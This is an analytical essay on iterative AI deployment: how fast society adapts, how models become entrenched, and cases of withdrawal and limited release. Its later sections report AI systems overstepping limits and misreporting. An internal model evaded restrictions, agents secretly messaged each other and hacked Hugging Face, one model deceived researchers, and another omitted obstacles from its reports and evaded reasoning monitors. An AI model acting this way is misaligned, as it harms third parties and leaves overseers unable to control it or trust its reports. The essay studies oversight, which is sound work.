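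Some adaptation fits easily into four months. Services Australia closed its portal within days of learning about the hack, and the minister responsible asked for the data to move to a newer, better-protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By September 29 the government had ordered every department to review its outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. Replacing those systems will take longer. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* covers an advisory in which the Australian government warned that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack was shrinking from days to hours. Services Australia's five-day response would have been too slow if criminals had been trying to exploit the same weakness.

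Lawmakers are much slower. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator with power to impose heavy penalties, but will not introduce the legislation until 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers, were not due to start until August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which came into force on July 27, postponed the first of these duties until December 2, 2027, and others until August 2, 2028. At seven weeks per record, about ten models will take the lead during the 16 months of the first delay.

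The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this comparison measures the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products, and they argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organizations change. Factory owners took decades to get much out of electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and working routines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On their view, the changes that society must adapt to will take decades, even if new models arrive every few weeks.

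This argument is persuasive for jobs, schools and hospitals, where AI changes little until somebody reorganizes the work. A record test score doesn't give a hospital a new way to treat patients, and a law passed two years after a model's release may still come before most hospitals use the model. The argument is weaker for accidents and attacks, which can harm people and organizations that haven't adopted the model, as when OpenAI's model entered Services Australia's portal although the agency wasn't using it.

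Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer even in this case. They recommend resilience, meaning defenses that work against many threats. The Medicare portal was an old system that a human intruder might also have entered, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Securing old government computers was good advice before AI and still is. But following it means moving faster than governments usually do, so slow adoption doesn't remove the time limit for this kind of harm.

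### Whether a release brings the next one sooner

A release can also alarm competitors into releasing sooner, which leaves less time to learn from it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In the first week of February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot a day later. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot, Claude, released it in March. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) argued that the ChatGPT launch appeared to have spurred companies to cut corners, which is consistent with Bing's first ten days.

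Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the manner of release would affect competition. They predicted that waiting six more months and promoting the model more quietly would reduce the pressure on rivals, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). The company added that quiet launches had limited effect when people could easily try a new ability.

It is harder to say how much preparation time ChatGPT took away. Google had shown its own conversational model in 2021, and some company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. Suppose a release gives the public w extra months of warning and brings the next, more dangerous generation forward by d months. People gain preparation time only if w is greater than d. If a rival would have launched a similar chatbot a year later, w is 12. If the excitement also brought in enough money and staff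 to advance later models by 18 months, d is 18, and the public had six months less to prepare. Nobody has measured d, and OpenAI usually counts only w in its statements about adaptation.

Defenders of release reply that secrecy would leave the public less prepared, because companies would keep building without outsiders knowing. The Medicare case supports them in one respect, since its model was private and no user or journalist could notice what it had done. Governments also paid much more attention to AI after ChatGPT. European legislators, for example, added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act during negotiations. If competitors would have raced in private anyway, d is small and the case for release is strong.

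A developer can publish a model's test results and accidents without opening the model to customers. This warns the public while putting less pressure on rivals to launch a product, though it may still reveal that an ability is possible, and rivals can act on that. When the harm falls on outsiders, the report matters more than access to the model, because victims need to hear about the breach and have no use for the model itself.

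At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a law requiring such reports. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already tell Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Albanese said in November that reporting would become mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The published recommendations are more cautious and call for officials to consider time limits for reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they include no reporting rule or start date.

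## How release makes a model's use hard to undo

A developer that learns of a fault in time must still be able to act on it. Premise 5 of the argument for iterative deployment is that a developer can change or withdraw a release that goes wrong. Critics object that release weakens this ability, because the use that reveals a model's faults also entrenches the model.

One version of a model, one company's service, and the general practice of using such systems can each become entrenched in this way. The difference matters in Collingridge's example, which was about driving in general. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car model, and a driver can buy another make, but neither makes a town depend less on driving.

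### Attachment to GPT-4o

In April 2025, users' complaints helped OpenAI find a fault in GPT-4o. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

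On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time the company went ahead. Retiring the model from ChatGPT had taken about six months, and programmers could still use it through the API.

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had made a newer model the default and had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, while the percentage appears to cover everyone. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million users ChatGPT had in April 2025 is half a million people.

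People protested GPT-4o's removal under the hashtag #Keep4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other posts came from people who relied on GPT-4o for work, one of whom called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business", and from people angry at losing the choice to use it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and found that nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the limits of a company's power over its models.

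*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) instead interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost ability. That explanation is too simple if nearly three-quarters of the posts in the smaller study showed no sign of attachment. But people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not a random sample of users, so none of these studies can show how many people depended on the model.

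*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. Most faults, such as calculator hacking, have no such defenders. But a model that flatters people gives them a reason to defend it, so users may resist efforts to correct the fault that most needs correcting.

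The protest also affected GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI wrote that the feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got improved personalities and controls for warmth. Developers learn from use what people like as well as what harms them, and the two lessons can conflict. Williams and colleagues found that replies encouraging emotional reliance were two and a half times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Nobody has shown that the friendlier style caused the increase.

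### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

A company's whole service is harder to replace than a single model version, because customers build the service into their work. The US government had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, including for classified work. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that on February 27 President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military platforms.

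Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it the same six months to hand its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) noted that Hegseth did not explain why a security risk could stay on classified networks for so long. The likely reason is that the military could not replace Anthropic's services sooner.

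The Pentagon missed the six-month deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. On September 10, two weeks after it passed, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Only in early October, about seven months after the order, did the Pentagon confirm that it had stopped using them.

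Accounts of the delay conflict. Michael said that Maven, the military's platform for organizing intelligence, had stopped using Claude "months ago". According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven, and that the military had used Claude in operations against Iran until the week before the announcement. Michael was defending the government's order, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, concluded from the delay that "these things are not just plug and play".

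Other causes probably contributed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, so the Pentagon was replacing a tool that its analysts were using in a war. The order's legality was also in dispute. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and one in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Because the government acted over contract terms, not a fault found in use, the case is evidence about how long a withdrawal takes but not about whether anyone would order one after finding a fault.

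Some customers can leave much faster. Capital Brief reported that, within days of the order, defense technology companies were in "active processes to replace the service with another one". Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*, citing The Information, reports that managers at Meta and Microsoft had told staff to use Claude less and switch to the companies' own tools to save money. How long it takes to replace a service seems to depend on how deeply it is built into other systems and whether a substitute is ready.

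The Pentagon kept using AI but switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said its mistake had been to be "solely reliant on one model". Using several suppliers follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open and would make the next change of supplier easier, but it does not reduce dependence on AI itself. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

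### Income and fixed costs

Developers also come to depend on their releases. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026, giving outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. American rules require an audit of the yearly figures in a prospectus. Half-year figures are usually unaudited, and the customer numbers that follow are the company's own counts.

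Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 30. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that these customers include more than half of the Fortune 500. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers together spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

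Most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use and can spend less next month, so this growth doesn't prove that customers are trapped. Anthropic has less freedom to cut its spending. Daily Sabah reports that it has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade for computing power, and that it must pay for many portions of this whether or not it uses them. Spread evenly, that would be more than $50 billion a year. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. Collingridge recommended keeping fixed costs low, and these commitments raise them.

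Kahawatungu adds up the named contracts to about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Even with no sales, that would cover more than two years of payments at $50 billion a year, though not salaries or other costs. So Anthropic could afford a pause of a few months, but it could not permanently give up its best models without finding another way to pay for the computers.

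Enforcing the rules also costs money. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of its revenue for the first half of the year would be between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more revenue it has to give up. Five customers also supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, so a few firms could make it reluctant to change a model they rely on.

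Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of advanced models, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In all these cases, a company runs the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot change or delete other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep using it.

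In the earlier sum for the loss from a mistake, U, the time it takes to undo one, has no upper limit for published parameters. The harm ends only when people stop wanting the model or others learn to defend themselves. Suppose better defenses halve the monthly harm, h, every H months. The total after discovery is then

h × H / ln 2.

If H is six months, the total is about 8.7 months of harm at the original rate. A company that hosted the same model and withdrew it within a month would limit the harm to one month's worth. If nobody finds a defense, H and the total harm are both infinite.

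Publishing a model's parameters also benefits users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's, nobody could have taken the model from the people who wanted to keep it. Hegseth complained that the military should never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", and no supplier can withdraw a model that a customer already holds. Publishing the parameters therefore leaves society least able to change course, even though it leaves individual customers most free to do so.

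### What a developer can switch off

Defenders of iterative deployment can reasonably reply that models hosted by their developers are easier to change than cars. Cleaning up cars meant waiting for drivers to replace them or recalling them one at a time. A developer can give every user a new version of a hosted model by changing one program, as OpenAI did when it reversed, within about a day, a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

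Developers also retire old versions routinely. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT. It removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, about four months after releasing it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Workplaces can get older models back for a limited period while they adapt, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. GPT-4o's second removal succeeded partly because OpenAI had made its successors friendlier and waited until few people still chose the old model. A developer can also cancel a release before anybody depends on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

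The reply is convincing for versions but less so for abilities, because a developer that retires a model usually has a better one to offer. Cases in which people lost an ability and got nothing stronger in return are a better test of whether developers can undo a release.

| Withdrawal | Time in use beforehand | Time taken to withdraw it | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | 3 days | Less than 2 days | The previous version of the same model |
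| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 to February 2026 | 15 months | About 6 months | Newer, more capable models |
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, March 2026 | 4 months | Routine retirement | Newer models in the same family |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | More than a year | About 7 months | Rival companies' latest models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Hours | Less capable Claude models, for 19 days |

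Only the last of these is a clear counterexample. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

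This shows that a company can withdraw its most capable models within hours. It is weaker evidence that a developer would choose to, because Anthropic acted under legal compulsion and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a minor finding. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

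The withdrawal was also short. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests, which the service passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This narrower restriction outlasted the shutdown, so it is a modest second counterexample. Developers seem more willing to restrict part of a model than to withdraw it entirely.

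Even a permanent shutdown would not have removed the ability that worried the government. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which publishes the parameters of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. If it is correct, the government was able to switch off the model with the strongest safeguards but not copies of a model that anyone could download.

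Users quickly formed expectations about Fable 5, even though they had barely used it. Anthropic planned to drop the model from its ordinary subscriptions after July 7 and charge for each use. After complaints online, it extended subscribers' access to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The dispute was about price, not safety, but it came less than a month after the model's release, and the model had been unavailable for most of that time.

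The table also suggests that delay makes withdrawal harder. The two releases whose withdrawal began after three days were gone within two more days. Claude at the Pentagon and GPT-4o had each been in use for more than a year, and removing them took half a year or longer. Four cases with such different causes can't establish a rule, and Anthropic moved quickly in June in large part because of a legal order. Still, this is what one would expect if people need time to build their work and habits around a model. The time to undo a mistake, U, would then grow with the time taken to find it, F. Finding a mistake late would therefore prolong the harm both before and after anyone notices it.

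### How each kind of entrenchment scores

Collingridge asked how quickly and cheaply people can undo a mistake. The three kinds of entrenchment get very different answers.

| What people depend on | How quickly they have undone it | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, hosted by its developer | Hours to about 6 months | Lost work and attachment | Mostly passes |
| One version, with published parameters | Never | Harm continues until defenses improve | Fails |
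| One company's service | Days to begin, about 7 months at the Pentagon | Rebuilding the systems around it | Passes if a substitute is ready |
| The general practice | No example among these cases | Unknown | Untested, and probably fails |

The general practice of using AI models is the hardest to undo because no single company controls it. Suppose a developer with 30% of the market withdraws its models over a harm that all such models cause, and nine in ten of its customers move to rivals. Total use falls by 3%, while the developer loses all its income. A government could order every company to stop at once, but people could still run their own copies of published models.

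People don't always need to give up a practice to control its harms. Regulators cut the pollution from cars without ending driving, and a change to a hosted model spreads much faster than a cleaner engine. When engineers know how to fix the fault that causes a harm, they can do so in every hosted model while people keep using them. General dependence matters most for harms without a known fix, because the only remedy is then to stop using the models.

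The practice may also be less entrenched than the revenue suggests. The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that generative AI assisted at most 3.5% of American working hours in 2024, and the country could probably have given that up without much difficulty. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 40 times its revenue for all of 2024, though spending is a poor measure of how hard something is to give up. Some harms may appear only when most offices, schools and agencies use these systems, as smog appeared only once there were millions of cars. By then, developers could still replace any one model in days, but reducing those harms would require everyone to agree to use the models less.

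## Limited release and internal use as a middle course

People find a model's faults by using it, but they also come to depend on it. A developer can limit this dependence and still learn about the faults by keeping the group of users small. It can give the model to a few chosen customers and watch closely what happens, or let only its own staff use it. Either way, fewer people will protest or have to rebuild their work if the developer withdraws the model.

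Releasing a model to only a few users doesn't guarantee that the release will be easy to undo. The Pentagon was a single customer, and it took about seven months to stop using Claude. A limited release stays easy to undo only if the chosen users avoid building the model into anything they can't do without. But if nobody relies on the model during the trial, the developer learns little about what happens when people do.

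### What experts expect from staged release

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI, including staged release. In a staged release, a developer would begin with a few users and applications and widen access as monitoring gave it more confidence. It would have to complete these steps before publishing a model's parameters.

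Many of the experts thought staged release would help developers notice unforeseen risks while the effects were small, and give them time to adjust their safeguards. Others pointed out that some harms appear only at a larger scale or among more varied users. For example, if nearly all job applicants use a chatbot to write their cover letters, the letters look alike and employers can no longer use them to choose between candidates. A trial with 1% of applicants wouldn't reveal this, however closely the developer watched, because each letter is harmless on its own.

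The experts also warned that people planning serious misuse can wait for the full release. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million future users would misuse a model, and the developer first opens it to 10,000 of the million, chosen at random. About 10 of the misusers will get early access. If eight of them hold off while the monitoring is tightest, the developer sees two, multiplies by 100 and expects 200 misusers, a fifth of the true number. In practice the error would probably be larger, because developers choose early users they trust. One expert worried that such a trial gives false assurance.

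Uuk and colleagues prioritized eight measures, and staged release wasn't one of them. The three with the broadest support were incident reports, independent audits before release and risk assessments before release. The survey has limits, since only a quarter of the invited experts took part and few of them worked in industry. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. No regulator provided that oversight for the limited releases that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make in 2026.

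Someone also has to decide whether a stage has gone well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, reviewers between stages can do little more than check whether anything has visibly gone wrong.

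### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described a case that went much as supporters of limited use would hope. It had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and in May it had announced that the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used the model under monitoring.

When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. According to OpenAI, this one often kept trying. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions, then posted the results on a public website, where the benchmark's rules asked for entries. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

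OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had noticed that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested these measures by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining cases to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

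The replay was a fairly easy test, because the situations came from the same period of use that had inspired the safeguards. OpenAI gave no counts and acknowledged that a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before. The weeks of renewed use without serious trouble are more convincing evidence, though only a limited group was using the model.

OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience did support premise 1, that use reveals faults that testing misses. But the users were employees, and what they learned helped OpenAI repair the same model, not a successor. If staff can find such faults under monitoring, a developer has less reason to expose the public to find them. The case is therefore better evidence for limited use than for wide release. It doesn't help with lessons that depend on who the users are, such as how many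 customers want to send medical spam.

Even this use had effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people working on the benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark, so a rival's model had built on the work of a model that no customer could use. OpenAI could not take the result back, though it was useful and did no obvious damage.

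### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20. The same day, its investigators linked the attack on Hugging Face to other agents the company had been testing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to research models that the company began training in May and June and did not intend to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not learn of their significance. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and then resumed testing the models' hacking skills.

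The agents were soon exchanging messages again. The hacking test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Stuck agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, and on July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was behind most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part. Some agents declined to join and called the attack unethical in their reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

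Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they continued because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so their attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, eight days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's own staff had seen the first signs. The time taken to detect the fault, which Collingridge calls F, was long even though OpenAI was running the model on its own computers and had no customers to consult.

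In this case the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than in public use, although staged release assumes that danger grows with each step toward the public. OpenAI had tested them without its products' full safeguards to find out what they could do. When it later added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. If an unprotected model caused an incident in one task out of 100, and a protected one in one out of 10,000, then 1,000 test tasks would cause as many incidents as 100,000 customer tasks, about ten each. OpenAI measured the reduction on a single test after the event, so the factor may differ elsewhere.

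OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made this judgment in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its monitors, but it suggests that the warning signs were detectable.

Irregular, an outside firm testing OpenAI's models, had trouble isolating a test, as OpenAI itself had. OpenAI disclosed in August that Irregular had meant to keep the models off the internet, but a setup error let them reach it. A company that gives a model to expert testers before release therefore has to worry about the testers' computers as well as its own.

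### Three pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models four times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI had found | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | The long-running model was evading restrictions | Staff access to the model | Limited access returned, with new monitoring |
| July and August | Agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the coming Astra model might have severe hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Training resumed in stages, with stricter isolation |
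| September 20 to October 1 | A research model had used a setup error to reach the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Work resumed without internet access |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not keep reliably to its assigned tasks | Its release, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

Alongside the summer pause, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. It had focused on staff use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

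The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its own defenses. They found ways out that the company hadn't known about, which it then closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw, since corrected, in a widely used data-compression program. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

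OpenAI gave up a planned product in only one of the four cases, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

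On a favorable reading, the strategy worked. OpenAI found faults in its own models, stopped, made changes and resumed before any customer depended on them. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was quicker and easier than withdrawing GPT-4o. A kind of monitoring that OpenAI had built for one long-running model also became a general requirement by August. OpenAI presented the summer pause as putting into practice its promise to slow or stop development.

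The unfavorable reading is that the same fault kept returning. The long-running model kept trying when blocked, got past restrictions and looked for other systems' answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all of this on a larger scale. In September another research model got out onto the internet, and GPT-6.1 Astra still had trouble staying within its instructions.

The long-running model's behavior was still a very good guide to what the research agents did in the July attack. OpenAI probably also had the right remedy by then, since it had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before July 20, but its monitors were not running on the hacking tests. So premise 2 of the argument for iterative deployment, that one model's record is good evidence about the next, held in this case, but premise 4, that developers use the lessons in time, failed inside a single company.

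GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test of whether the lessons of autumn carried over. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether it acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than the version OpenAI cancelled, but OpenAI released it even though it was worse in this respect than the model already on sale.

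OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that when tests become more misleading from one model to the next, an equal score means the developer is falling behind. He is right that an equal score can't by itself support the favorable reading, but it doesn't establish that the model's behavior got worse either.

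The favorable reading describes fairly well what OpenAI did once its managers understood a problem, but it leaves out the preceding weeks, when some employees had seen warning signs and outsiders were exposed. The pauses also hurt OpenAI. In their November post on human control, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want common standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind less careful ones. Until such standards exist, each new pause will be harder for a company to justify to its investors.

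A plan for gradual release also doesn't cover models that nobody plans to release. The models behind the Hugging Face attack, the September escape and the Medicare breach were research or experimental models inside OpenAI. OpenAI has begun moving to review models earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration.

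### Restricted access to hacking abilities

A developer can also give different outside users different levels of access. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so it makes sense to give it to defenders first. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted its most dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

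Developers learn different things from these two arrangements. Anthropic could learn from Mythos Preview's users how skilled organizations put such a model to work, but not how the general public would. OpenAI could learn from ordinary customers how Astra handles spreadsheets, programming or personal advice, and from its testers how the restricted functions behave. OpenAI gets a fuller picture but takes a greater risk, because every customer is using a model that has the dangerous ability, and anyone who gets around the safeguards can use that ability at once.

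Limited release also helps the chosen users adapt. A software company with early access can find and fix flaws in its own products before attackers have a comparable model. This adaptation doesn't require the developer to learn anything. Its value depends on who gets access and how long they have before another developer releases a similar model. A small hospital or a town council with old computers is unlikely to be chosen, although it may be the easiest target. One expert in Uuk and colleagues' survey raised the related concern that restricting early access could create inequality.

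A limited release to trusted users doesn't teach a developer much about how well its safeguards will resist attack. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, within three days of its release. Anthropic could have watched selected partners use Mythos 5, their version of the same model, for a year without discovering that weakness, because the partners had no reason to attack safeguards meant to stop other people.

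Expert users also can't show how much the model would help a beginner. A professional who uses Astra to find a flaw in an hour might have found it alone in a week. It would be more worrying if Astra let someone find a flaw they could never have found alone, and a developer can learn whether it does only by watching people without the skill. The developer could do this without a public release by recruiting unskilled volunteers, giving half of them the model, and comparing how far the two groups get on an isolated network. The developer would still not know how many beginners outside the experiment want to try.

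### What the public no longer sees

By late November 2026, companies were keeping their strongest models internal for longer, and some employees thought those models might never be released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that surpassed every public one in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Neither had announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released new models that month. Anthropic added that keeping a system internal doesn't remove the risk, as the July attack had already shown.

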